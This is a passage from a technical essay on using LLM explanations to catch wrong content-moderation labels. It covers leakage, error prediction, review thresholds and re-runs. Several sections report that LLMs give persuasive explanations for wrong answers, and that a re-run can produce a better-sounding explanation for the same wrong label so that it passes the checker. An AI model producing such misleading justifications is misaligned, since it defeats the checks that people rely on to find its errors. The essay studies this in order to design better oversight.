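| RORA without corrections | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Without corrections, one leaking sentence scored more than five times as high as the facts. If the logarithms are natural, 0.673 is close to the maximum of 0.69 for an evenly balanced yes/no question, so the facts could add almost nothing to the leak. With RORA, the facts scored nearly the same with and without the leak, and the two empty explanations scored about a third as high.

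On multiple-choice questions whose options changed each time, REV also ranked both versions with real reasons above the empty ones, while LAS gave its highest score, 0.506, to the bare answer. The difference between REV and RORA therefore matters most when the labels are fixed, as they are in moderation.

RORA's scores also matched human judgments better. Crowd workers judged explanations by four LLMs for 229 questions, and RORA's scores put the LLMs in the same order as the workers did, with GPT-4 first. For individual explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 is still too weak to decide which individual posts a moderator should review.

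A moderation team would have trouble applying RORA unchanged. RORA's evaluator reads the post, which often reveals the label by itself, so even a good explanation would add little. Removing the post from the evaluator's input would solve this, but a worse problem would remain, because RORA would treat some good evidence as a leak. A word that predicts "True" on yes/no questions about horses or sports teams probably is a leak, but in moderation a word such as "warns" may be the reason for the label. A simple model would flag "warns" because it occurs mostly in explanations of threats, and RORA would then teach the evaluator to ignore it.

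### Testing explanations on other inputs

Another way to deal with leakage is to use explanations for a task where knowing the label doesn't help. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) let a "student" model see a teacher model's explanations during training but not during the test. Zhao and Daumé later evaluated their preference-trained models in a similar way. Pruthi and colleagues were worried about leaks that contain no label words. For example, a model that explains its labels by highlighting words could mark the first word of a text for one label and the second word for another.

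An LLM could produce such a code by accident. If it usually starts explanations of threats with "The writer" and explanations of insults with "This post", a checker trained on its labels could learn to rely on the opening words alone. A word search would not find this pattern. The team could look for it by training a simple model on only the first two words of each explanation. If that model predicts the label much better than chance, the opening words are giving the label away.

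More recent studies mostly avoid the problem by testing whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer on a different input. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the predictors already knew the model's first answer, so an explanation that only repeated it gave them no new information. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a similar test as a training objective, scoring a model's explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

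*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this idea to 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller LLMs would answer the second question of each pair, given their answer to the first. Explanations written after the first answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

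Some of that larger gain may be another kind of leakage. In one published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning about the first question already includes the fact that the passage has no information about that office. Reasoning by one LLM, Llama, raised the accuracy of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and the accuracy of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, and may have come from information about the passage.

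These tests are better than LAS, REV or RORA at measuring whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. They don't replace the support check, because they need new inputs and more answers from the LLM. They also evaluate a model's explanations on average, so a team that has to decide whether one explanation supports one label still has to deal with leakage in that explanation.

### Keeping the label out of the explanation

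The easiest precaution is to tell the LLM not to state the label. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct answers to yes/no questions and asked for explanations of two to five sentences without "Yes/No", "True/False" or any synonyms. The paper doesn't report how often Gemini followed this instruction. Such a ban suits yes/no answers better than moderation labels, because any good reason for a moderation label hints at it. An LLM that follows the ban on synonyms strictly may give only a vague explanation such as "The tone and content fit this category".

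Masking works on existing explanations. A program replaces each label name, and related forms such as "threaten" and "insulting", with a neutral marker. The team should do this both before training the checker and before scoring, so that the checker has to learn from the reasons. Explanation C becomes "It is [label] because it is [label]", and the checker can no longer tell which label the LLM chose. The explanation that ends "which makes this an insult" no longer names its label, so the mismatch between its reasons and the LLM's label shows again.

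Masking often removes too much or too little. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes court cases that contained the numbers of the laws a model was supposed to predict. The researchers masked every number, which removed the leak but presumably also hid ages, dates and sums of money. In content moderation, masking "threatens" in the explanation "The writer threatens to burn down the shop" removes part of the reason, though the rest is still clear enough.

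The surrounding grammar can also reveal a masked word. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models learned to use such clues, especially around negation. In "The writer does [label] want to hurt anyone", for example, the missing word is almost certainly "not". Explanations for "neither" are particularly likely to give the label away. Masking turns "The post contains no threat and no insult" into "The post contains no [label] and no [label]", which still clearly points to "neither".

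Cutting the explanation off before it states the label avoids the marker. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* to study how well small models can finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. They ranked 12 reasoning models by how much their reasoning helped the small models, then ranked them again using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, so early answers had not determined the original result. But their texts often ran to thousands of tokens, while a one-sentence explanation that begins "This is an insult because" would have almost nothing left after the cut.

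Swapping the label's name leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) uses such a swap to test LLMs that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. The researchers change only the label that the judge sees and measure how far and in which direction the score moves. Because the evidence stays fixed, any change in the score must come from the label.

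A team could adapt this to the checker by scoring each explanation once with every label name in turn and averaging the probabilities. Take "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns, which makes this an insult", and suppose the checker gives these probabilities:

| Label named in the explanation | Threat | Insult | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (original) | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Threat | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
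| Neither | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The original explanation would pass, but the average is highest for "threat", which reveals the mismatch. For explanation C, the checker would predict whichever label the sentence named, so the average would be about a third for each label. The method triples the checker's work but still takes little compute. However, it can't detect paraphrases of a label. "The post is demeaning and meant to offend" has no label name to swap, so it would still pass.

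## Does an unsupported label tend to be a wrong label?

Once a team has dealt with leakage, a low score means that the explanation gives little reason for the label. Most teams care more about whether the label is wrong. The check helps them find errors only if

P(wrong | unsupported) > P(wrong | supported)

or, equivalently, if the checker flags a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones.

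An unsupported label is plausibly more likely to be wrong, because an LLM's explanation draws on the post as well as on the label. If the label doesn't fit the post, the explanation may still describe what the post contains. For example, the LLM might label a threat an insult but write, "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns." But an LLM can also label a threat correctly and add only that "the tone and content fit this category", so the smaller model flags a correct label. Or the LLM can label the threat an insult and invent some abuse to match, and the wrong label will pass the check.

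Good arguments for wrong answers mislead even readers who have more information than the checker. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. With an explanation, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with only 10% when the added text gave no reason for the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect on people who, like the checker, had no means of verifying an answer. Explanations made them more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

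More capable LLMs may make this worse. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs judge answers by seven other models, using each answer's justification. The most accurate models tended to write the least helpful justifications, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Preference training also seemed to make errors harder to spot. On school mathematics problems, the judges accepted some wrong answers when they saw no justification. Seeing the justification led them to reject 72% of these answers if the model that wrote them had not yet had preference training, but only 60% if it had.

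### Predicting errors in classroom labels

No published study seems to have measured how well an encoder's support scores predict errors. The closest evidence comes from the classroom study by Ahtisham and colleagues. Trained educators had marked six "talk moves" in its 63 lesson transcripts, such as Restating (repeating a student's words exactly) and Pressing for Reasoning (asking students to explain). The lessons contain about 10,500 distinct teacher utterances, and each could get a label from four LLMs (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The abstract's figure of 30,300 teacher utterances is a count of annotations.

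The error detector worked like this:

1. The researchers compared every LLM label with the educators' label and recorded whether it was right.
2. They turned each explanation into a list of word weights (TF-IDF), which are highest for words that are frequent in that explanation but rare in others.
3. They trained five simple classifiers on 24,190 explanations to predict whether the label was right, without giving them the utterance.
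4. They tested the classifiers on the other 6,110 explanations, which came from different transcripts.

The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Its precision was 0.807, its recall was 0.854, and its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.830. The other four classifiers scored between 0.789 and 0.812.

The recall of 0.854 is easy to misread because the paper describes it in two ways. The abstract treats it as the share of wrong labels that the classifier found, but the results section treats it as the share of right labels that the classifier kept. If the second reading is correct, the published precision, recall and accuracy (81.1%) imply that about 54% of the test labels were right, and that the classifier caught about 76% of the wrong labels and rejected 15% of the right ones. Accepting every label would then have given an F1 of 0.70, so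 the classifier's F1 of 0.83 is an improvement of only 0.13.

The study also covers only errors in the talk moves that the LLMs found. The LLMs didn't explain moves they overlooked, so the classifiers had no explanations to read for those. A moderation pipeline that asks for explanations only of threats and insults would likewise have no explanation to check when the LLM labels a threat "neither".

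### Missing support or hedged wording

The classifiers could have succeeded by using the wording and length of explanations, without measuring support. Ahtisham and colleagues report that explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to contain hedges such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". They were also longer for most moves. Explanations of right labels used more causal words such as "because", but these were too rare to identify many errors. They appeared 0.18 times per 100 words for right labels and 0.12 times for wrong ones, or about once in every 28 and 42 explanations of 20 words, respectively.

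Some of the hedges didn't express doubt about the label. In the paper's main example of a wrong label, the teacher is, according to the explanation, clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Here "might" is part of the teacher's mathematical point, and the sentence also contains "because", supposedly a sign of a right label. The researchers removed common English words before training, and some widely used lists of such words include "might" and "could", so the classifiers' input may not have included the clearest hedges.

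In other examples, the explanation does seem not to support the label. One LLM assigned the label Restating with the explanation that the teacher repeats a key part "for clarification, changing the words". That conflicts with the definition of Restating and points to Revoicing, the label for rephrasing a student's idea. An explanation-only checker should catch this error. It would probably miss another error, in which the LLM wrongly assigned Keeping Everyone Together, because the explanation is almost the definition of that label: "The teacher asks a question to ensure all students are following."

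The classifiers may also have learned which labels are usually wrong. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, tested LLMs on the same collection of lessons. When GPT-5 had definitions but no examples, 65% of its Pressing for Accuracy labels were right, compared with 17% of its Pressing for Reasoning labels. Explanations often paraphrase the move, so a classifier could recognise Pressing for Reasoning and predict an error without assessing the reason given. With GPT-5's figures, a rule that accepts the labels GPT-5 usually gets right and rejects the others would be correct for 56% to 83% of labels, depending on the move. The random forest was correct for 81% overall. Ahtisham and colleagues don't report how well the label alone predicts errors, so it is unclear how much the explanations added.

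Their specialist classifiers are a better test because each was trained on explanations for only one move, so recognising the move could not help a classifier. The table compares their F1 scores with the F1 score from accepting every label, assuming that the average precision Vanacore and Kizilcec measured for the four LLMs also applies here.

| Move | Labels that were right | F1 from accepting all | F1 of the specialist |
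|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for Accuracy | 63% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Restating | 53% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Getting Students to Relate | 54% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Pressing for Reasoning | 16% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

For three of the four moves, the wording of the explanation evidently helps predict whether the label is right. For Getting Students to Relate (to another student's ideas), the specialist did worse than accepting every label, although it improved on the general classifier's 0.15. These results don't separate the effect of support from that of hedging. To do that, researchers could score how strongly each explanation supports its label, then test whether the score still predicts errors among explanations for the same move with similar amounts of hedging.

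The distinction matters because hedging is an unreliable sign of error in other settings. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one that left out what the question was about. They found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but there were too few of them to help much. The AUROC was 0.56, meaning that if answers were ranked by hedging, a random wrong answer would rank as more doubtful than a random right one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study tested direct answers rather than explanations of labels, but its results suggest that a checker trained on one LLM's hedges could fail on another's. Even among the four classroom LLMs, the random forest's F1 was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3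 but only 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Words for and against a label

Patil examined the content of DeepSeek-R1's explanations more directly by comparing them with evidence from an outside model. The texts were film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. The outside model was a linear classifier, which gives every word a weight for or against each label. Patil counted how many of the strongest supporting and contradicting words in each text the explanation mentioned.

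With up to five words of each kind, explanations of right labels on news articles mentioned 53% of the supporting words and 15% of the contradicting ones, compared with 47% and 25% for wrong labels. The other datasets showed the same pattern. The share of supporting words mentioned fell most on the short descriptions, from 52% for right labels to 30% for wrong ones. On film reviews, the share of contradicting words mentioned rose from 13% to 20%.

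A support check needs explanations of wrong labels to undermine those labels. The explanations in the paper seem to do this, but that depends on which label the words contradict. The paper's introduction refers to the predicted label, but according to its description of the experiment, the linear classifier's own prediction determined which words counted as contradicting. The two labels differ whenever the classifier disagrees with DeepSeek.

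Suppose DeepSeek labels a story about a football club's share price "Sports", and the linear classifier correctly chooses "Business". Words such as "club" and "season" would count as contradicting because they are evidence against "Business", but an explanation that mentions them supports DeepSeek's wrong label quite well. If many errors are like this, Patil's result shows that explanations of wrong labels cite misleading words, and a checker that reads only the explanations will tend to pass them.

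A second experiment supports this interpretation. Patil removed the contradicting words from news articles and had DeepSeek label them again. Compared with removing random words, this corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. The contradicting words seem to have helped mislead DeepSeek, because removing evidence against its wrong labels should have made it more likely to keep them.

### Explanations that are untrue to the text

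Ye and Durrett found in 2022 that whether an explanation was true to the text was usually a better sign of a correct answer than whether it supported the answer. They tried each test on InstructGPT, guessing that an answer was right if its explanation passed. An explanation passed the support test if it entailed the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for each test.

| Task and order | Answers that were right | Guess from truth | Guess from entailment |
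|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions, answer first | 54.8% | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| Synthetic questions, explanation first | 58.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Encyclopedia questions, answer first | 54.0% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Encyclopedia questions, explanation first | 62.0% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| e-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | not measured | 62.0% |

On the synthetic questions with the answer first, using entailment to predict whether an answer was right was barely better than assuming that every answer was right. On e-SNLI it was no better, because 98.8% of the explanations entailed their labels even though 38% of the labels were wrong. A perfect support check could therefore have flagged only 1.2% of those items.

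Putting the explanation before the answer made truth and entailment about equally useful for predicting correctness on the synthetic questions. An explanation that comes first can contain the right facts and still lead to the wrong answer, and a support check can detect this. But for text-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study, truth predicted correctness better than entailment in both orders, by 95.8% to 82.8% with the answer first and by 91.2% to 84.8% with the explanation first.

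A checker that can't see the post therefore lacks the signal that was usually better. More truthful explanations from current LLMs would contain fewer errors that a comparison with the post could find, but they wouldn't make support a better predictor of whether a label is correct.

A team can add a simple test of grounding without showing the post to the checker. Ye and Durrett measured what share of the words in an explanation also occurred in the input. They combined this share with InstructGPT's probabilities to decide which encyclopedia questions the model should answer. Averaged across different numbers of answered questions, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.8% with 64 labelled examples.

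But word overlap is a crude measure. "The writer warns of harm" is true of the shop post but shares no important word with it. For content moderation, having the LLM quote the words it relied on would probably work better. A program could then search the post for the quotation and would find that "worthless thief" isn't there.

### Posts with more than one defensible label

Sometimes a label counts as wrong only because another label is also reasonable. The post "You're pathetic, and you'll be sorry if you come back" contains both an insult and a threat. If the policy doesn't specify which takes priority, two careful moderators may choose different labels.

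Suppose the LLM chooses "insult" and its explanation mentions both parts of the post. The checker might divide its probability between "insult" and "threat", leaving a likelihood gap close to zero even though the label is defensible. If the explanation mentions only the abuse, the item will pass but count as a missed error if the moderator chose "threat". Both cases make support look like a worse predictor than it is.

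In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) studied this problem with 500 pairs of sentences that can have several valid entailment labels. Four experts had labelled the pairs and explained their choices, covering an average of 1.76 of the three possible labels per pair. A label counted as an error if, on a second look, its annotators no longer accepted their own explanations for it. Zuo and colleagues then asked four LLMs to explain every label they could justify and allowed them to leave out the rest. Three of the LLMs explained all three labels for practically every pair, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. An LLM's ability to argue for a label is therefore little evidence that the label is defensible.

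The LLMs next scored from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supported its label, and this time they could see the sentences. Zuo and colleagues ranked the experts' labels by these scores and measured average precision, which is high if the lowest-scoring labels are mostly errors. Results ranged from 13.6% to 26.8%, compared with 14.7% for a random ranking, and four of the twelve combinations of model and prompt did worse than random. The test was hard because the errors were real mistakes by experts and the LLMs scored explanations they had written themselves. It still shows that support scores can be nearly useless for finding errors, even when the scorer sees the input.

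The best result came from Llama-3.3-70B when its prompt included all four LLMs' explanations for all the labels. Including the competing explanations lowered its average score to 0.64, from 0.85 when it was given one explanation at a time. But several labels can be valid for the same item, and as Zuo and colleagues raised the score a label needed to pass, the models rejected more of the labels that the experts considered valid. These losses grew sharply from a threshold of about 0.7.

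Before measuring how well the checker predicts errors, a moderation team should record every label that its moderators would accept for each post. If the checker flags the label "insult" and "insult" is on that post's list, the flag is a false alarm, even if most moderators would have chosen "threat".

### How many flags are errors

Even a checker that separates right from wrong labels fairly well can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Let r be the share of labels that are wrong, d the share of wrong labels that the checker flags, and f the share of right labels that it flags. Then

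P(wrong | flagged) = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

In a hypothetical example, an LLM labels 10,000 posts, and the checker flags 60% of the wrong labels and 8% of the right ones.

| | 10% of labels wrong | 4% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 600 of 1,000 | 240 of 400 |
| Right labels flagged | 720 of 9,000 | 768 of 9,600 |
| All flags | 1,320 | 1,008 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 45% | 24% |
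| Share of unflagged labels that are errors | 4.6% | 1.8% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by d/f, or 7.5, but those odds start at 1 to 9 in one column and 1 to 24 in the other. An error rate of 4% is realistic for easy tasks, since DeepSeek-R1 got 3.5% of Patil's film reviews wrong. For half the flagged labels to be wrong at a 4% error rate, the checker could flag no more than 2.5% of the right labels while still catching 60% of the wrong ones.

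The same arithmetic applies to the classroom study. If its classifier caught 76% of wrong labels and rejected 15% of right ones, about 82% of the labels it rejected were wrong, because nearly half of all the labels were wrong. If only 10% of all the labels had been wrong, that share would fall to about 37% at the same rates. The rates might also get worse with a better LLM if its remaining errors come with more persuasive explanations, as the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest.

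Accuracy is a misleading measure of such a checker. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be correct 90% of the time without detecting a single error. In the 10% column, the checker's decisions are correct for 8,880 of the 10,000 labels, or 88.8%. This is lower than the 90% accuracy of accepting every label, although the checker finds 600 errors.

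A team can learn its own values of r, d and f only by having people label some of the posts that the checker didn't flag. Those posts contain the wrong labels with persuasive explanations. In the 10% column, a random sample of 500 unflagged posts would include about 23 such labels.

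## Flagging labels and asking the model again

When deciding which scores should trigger a flag, a team can also use the posts that people label to test the checker. Suppose the checker in the example with 1,000 wrong labels among 10,000 flagged every label with a likelihood gap below zero. The team could instead lower that threshold to flag only clear mismatches, or raise it to flag weakly supported labels too.

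### Choosing a threshold

The team needs a random sample of labelled posts that it did not use to train or calibrate the checker. It sorts them by likelihood gap and calculates, for each possible threshold, what share of the labels it would accept and how many of those are wrong. Plotting the error rate against the share accepted gives a risk–coverage curve. A few points on such a curve might look like this:

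| Flag if the gap is below | Flags | Wrong labels among them | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| −2 bits | 500 | 320 | 95% | 7.2% |
| 0 bits | 1,320 | 600 | 87% | 4.6% |
| +2 bits | 3,000 | 780 | 70% | 3.1% |

If a reviewer always finds the right label, reviewing an item is worthwhile when

P(wrong | score) × cost of an error > cost of a review

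Suppose a review costs $1 and a wrong label does $5 of damage. The team should then review any item with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Raising the threshold from −2 to 0 bits adds 820 flags, of which 280, or 34%, are errors, so the team would spend $820 to prevent $1,400 of damage. Raising it again to +2 bits adds 1,680 flags but only 180 errors, so the team would spend $1,680 to prevent $900 of damage. The team could miss this loss by looking only at the overall error rate, which is still above 20% because 26% of all 3,000 flags are errors. If missing a threat does more damage than missing an insult, the team can also set a different threshold for each label.

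A threshold from one dataset may not suit another. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) had GPT-4o label texts for three tasks and state how uncertain it was about each label. Sending every label with at least 10% uncertainty to experts left 3.0% of labels wrong for the political bias of articles, 7.1% for misinformation and 10.1% for headlines about global warming.

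Their own method calculates the threshold from a limit on errors:

1. The team chooses the largest share of wrong labels it will tolerate, ε, and the risk it will accept of exceeding that share, α.
2. Experts label a random sample of m items.
3. For each threshold, a program calculates the share μ of the sample that would be accepted with a wrong label, then an upper bound on that share for the whole dataset.
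4. The program loosens the threshold until the bound would exceed ε. Experts label everything that the threshold doesn't accept.

The simplest version of the bound is μ + z·σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the sample and z is 1.645 for α = 5%. In the moderation example, a threshold of 0 bits accepts 400 wrong labels, which is 4% of the 10,000. If a sample of 500 posts also gave 4%, the bound would be 5.4%, too high for a team that tolerates 5%. With 1,500 posts it would be 4.8%. A larger sample can therefore be worth the extra work because it allows a looser threshold.

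The method kept the error rate below a 5% limit on all three tasks in at least 95% of 1,000 runs. But it reduced expert labeling by only 14% to 28%, whereas the fixed threshold reduced it by 50% on misinformation and 63% on global warming. The method works with any score, so a team could use the likelihood gap, but an uninformative score would send more items to experts. The limit applies only to the dataset as a whole, so if threats are rare, most of them could be mislabeled while the overall error rate stays below 5%.

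### What each action can repair

Once the checker has flagged a label, the team has several options:

| Action | What it can repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Any error that the policy settles | Cost, and reviewers who defer to the LLM |
| Fresh run with the same prompt | Errors the LLM makes only occasionally | It repeats habitual errors |
| Run that shows the LLM the mismatch | A label that conflicts with a good explanation | The LLM may abandon a right label or just rewrite the explanation |
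| Different model | Errors specific to the first LLM | The models may share errors |
| Abstention | Nothing, but it keeps a doubtful label out of use | The post has no label |

Suppose the LLM labels the shop post a threat in 80 of 100 runs and an insult in the other 20. If the first run produced "insult", a fresh run has an 80% chance of correcting it. But if the LLM produces "insult" in 95 of 100 runs, a fresh run has only a 5% chance of correcting it. A fresh run is also unlikely to help if the team has set the LLM to be as consistent as possible.

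Showing the LLM the mismatch makes most sense for explanation A, "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns", because the explanation already points to the right label. Explanation B, "The tone and content fit this category", gives the LLM nothing to reconsider. For explanations like B, the second prompt could ask the LLM to quote the words in the post that justify the label.

A different model helps most if the team knows which model to trust for which posts. Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article in the political-bias task, and to estimate the uncertainty of the chosen label. With the same 5% limit, using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels, using Claude alone saved 8%, and choosing between them saved 42%.

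Abstaining makes sense when a missing label does less harm than a wrong one. However, the unlabeled posts will not be a random sample. If the checker often confuses threats with insults, abstaining will leave many posts on the border between the two unlabeled.

### What a human reviewer should see

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a verifier scores an LLM's labels and people relabel the most doubtful items, those with the lowest scores. According to Megagon Labs, the research lab that developed the system, the verifier uses 150 features. Of these, 70 describe the input, such as its readability, 7 describe the label, including the LLM's probability for it, and 73 describe the explanation, including how well it helps to predict the label.

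This verifier identified wrong labels among the 100 to 300 lowest-scoring items better than a baseline that used only the LLM's own probabilities. The extra features therefore helped as a group, but the comparison doesn't show how much the explanation features contributed. Because the verifier also used features of the input, the result is at best indirect evidence for a checker that uses only explanations.

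The researchers also asked crowd workers to label texts with no help, with the LLM's label, or with its label and explanation. When the LLM was right, more help made people more accurate. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no further difference. This drop in accuracy is a particular problem for flagged items, because nearly half of them have wrong labels in the moderation example.

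Reviewers take longer when the LLM's label is hidden. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts, then assigned labels without seeing the LLM's. The blind task took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly. If a moderator needs 30 seconds for each flagged post with the label visible, the 1,320 flags take 11 hours, and hiding the labels would add about five and a half hours. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the LLM's label and explanation only after the moderator has chosen a label, so the moderator can reconsider if the two labels differ.

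### When a re-run does more harm than good

A re-run can spoil right labels as well as correct wrong ones. If a re-run of the 1,320 flagged items corrects a share x of the 600 wrong labels and spoils a share s of the 720 right ones, then

net gain = 600x − 720s

If the LLM corrects half of the wrong labels that were flagged and changes 5% of the flagged right ones to wrong ones, it fixes 300 labels and spoils 36. This reduces the number of wrong labels by 264, from 1,000 to 736. If it corrects 20% and spoils 15%, it fixes 120 and spoils 108, so 1,320 extra LLM calls improve the dataset by only 12 labels. Careful human review of the same flags could correct up to 600.

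The re-run breaks even when x is 1.2 times s. If only 4% of labels are wrong, the checker flags 240 wrong labels and 768 right ones, and x has to be at least 3.2 times s for the re-run to break even. The better re-run would then gain about 82 labels, and the worse one would lose about 67.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 LLMs on school mathematics, general knowledge and yes/no questions. For Llama-3-8B, they compared simply asking the question again with using prompts that encouraged the model to be confident or to look for errors. The table gives averages across the three kinds of question, and its last two columns apply them to the moderation example, first to the flagged labels and then to all 10,000.

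| Second prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain, flagged labels | Net gain, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 90.9% | 29.3% | +110 | −526 |
| Encourage confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | +60 | −196 |
| Look for errors | 67.8% | 48.7% | +60 | −2,411 |

Asking the model to look for errors corrected the most wrong answers, but it also made so many right ones wrong that just asking again would be better. Using any of the three prompts on the full dataset would make the labels worse overall, because nine are right for every one that is wrong. At these rates, re-running the model helps only if the checker first picks out labels that are much more likely than average to be wrong.

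These models are old, so a team should measure the rates for its own LLM. Even in 2024, the rates differed widely between models. Asking again made GPT-4 Turbo less accurate on all three kinds of question but made Qwen2.5-72B more accurate on all three. The rates may also be worse for flagged labels than overall, because the LLM may have been unsure about a right label that it explained poorly.

None of these prompts told the model about a specific mismatch. Describing the mismatch would give the model more information when its label is wrong, but it would be misleading for the 720 correct labels, where the only fault may be in the explanation. Neutral wording might reduce this problem, such as asking the model to compare the post with every label definition instead of telling it that its label looks wrong.

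Repeating a poor re-run improves the labels very little. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models several rounds, assuming that the model corrects wrong labels at a constant rate x and makes right labels wrong at a constant rate s. The share of right labels then approaches x / (x + s), whatever it was at the start. Among the flagged labels, 55% are right initially. Repeating the better re-run would eventually raise this to 91%, but repeating the worse one would never raise it above 57%.

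### A better explanation for the same wrong label

A re-run can also pass the check without correcting the label. Suppose the LLM labels the shop post an insult again, but now explains that "the writer treats the reader with contempt". The checker would probably choose "insult" and the item would pass. This is worse than the original result, because the label is still wrong and no longer has the flag that might have exposed the error.

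LLMs can revise an explanation without reconsidering the answer. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had models criticise and rewrite the explanations they had given for their answers, to make the explanations reflect the models' reasoning more accurately. This is useful, but a label can still be wrong even if the explanation accurately describes how the model reached it.

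If a pipeline keeps asking the model until an item passes, it is more likely to accept a wrong label, because it selects for explanations that persuade the checker. If each new explanation for a wrong label has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Allowing only one re-run and keeping the original explanation is therefore safer. If the original explanation supported the new label, the team has some reason to accept it. If the label stays the same and only the explanation improves, the flag should remain and a person should review the post. The team should judge the re-run by how many wrong labels it corrects and how many correct labels it makes wrong in a hand-labelled sample, not by how many flags it clears.

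### Models that review every label

In some pipelines a model reviews every label, so there is no threshold for flagging. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Annotation Orchestration* on 1,881 messages that tutors wrote in 30 online mathematics sessions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet assigned each message one of 11 labels, such as Giving Hint or Revoicing, with a brief justification. The same model or a different one then checked the label against the definitions and kept or revised it. When a different model did the checking, it received the message as well as the first model's justification, so it did not judge the label from the explanation alone.

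Average agreement with the reference labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.32 before review. It rose to 0.64 when models reviewed their own labels and to 0.44 when they reviewed each other's. Self-review helped most with labels that depend on the tutor's intention, such as Prompting. Agreement improved less for praise and emotional support, which were already easy to recognise.

These gains are much larger than those Yang and colleagues found, perhaps because so many of the first labels were wrong that a review had few correct ones to change by mistake. The second prompt also made the models apply the definitions again, which may help more with a complicated set of labels than with a mathematics question. A moderation team would need to know how often the review corrects wrong labels and how often it makes correct ones wrong, but the results don't give these rates separately because kappa combines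 both kinds of change.

The reported averages are also inconsistent. The paper says all three models exceeded 0.60 after reviewing their own labels, with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT-5 at 0.73. The overall average should therefore be at least 0.70, but the paper gives it as 0.64. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

Gemini's result is harder to interpret because Gemini helped produce the reference labels. One researcher and Gemini labelled all the messages separately, and an outside reviewer chose between their labels for the 501 messages on which they differed. The reviewer sided with Gemini 53% of the time, so Gemini's labels from that stage matched about 88% of the final reference. Some of its improvement after self-review may have come from returning to those earlier labels. The researchers see no evidence of this bias because Gemini did not substantially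 outperform the other models before self-review. That is reassuring about its labels before self-review, but not about its labels afterwards, when it was the best of the three models.

When a different model did the checking, the result depended on the pair of models. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while GPT-5 sometimes made Gemini's worse. The paper describes Claude checking GPT-5 as harmful in one place and helpful in another. A team that plans to use a second LLM should test the exact pair, in the order it will use them.

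### Using agreement with a small model

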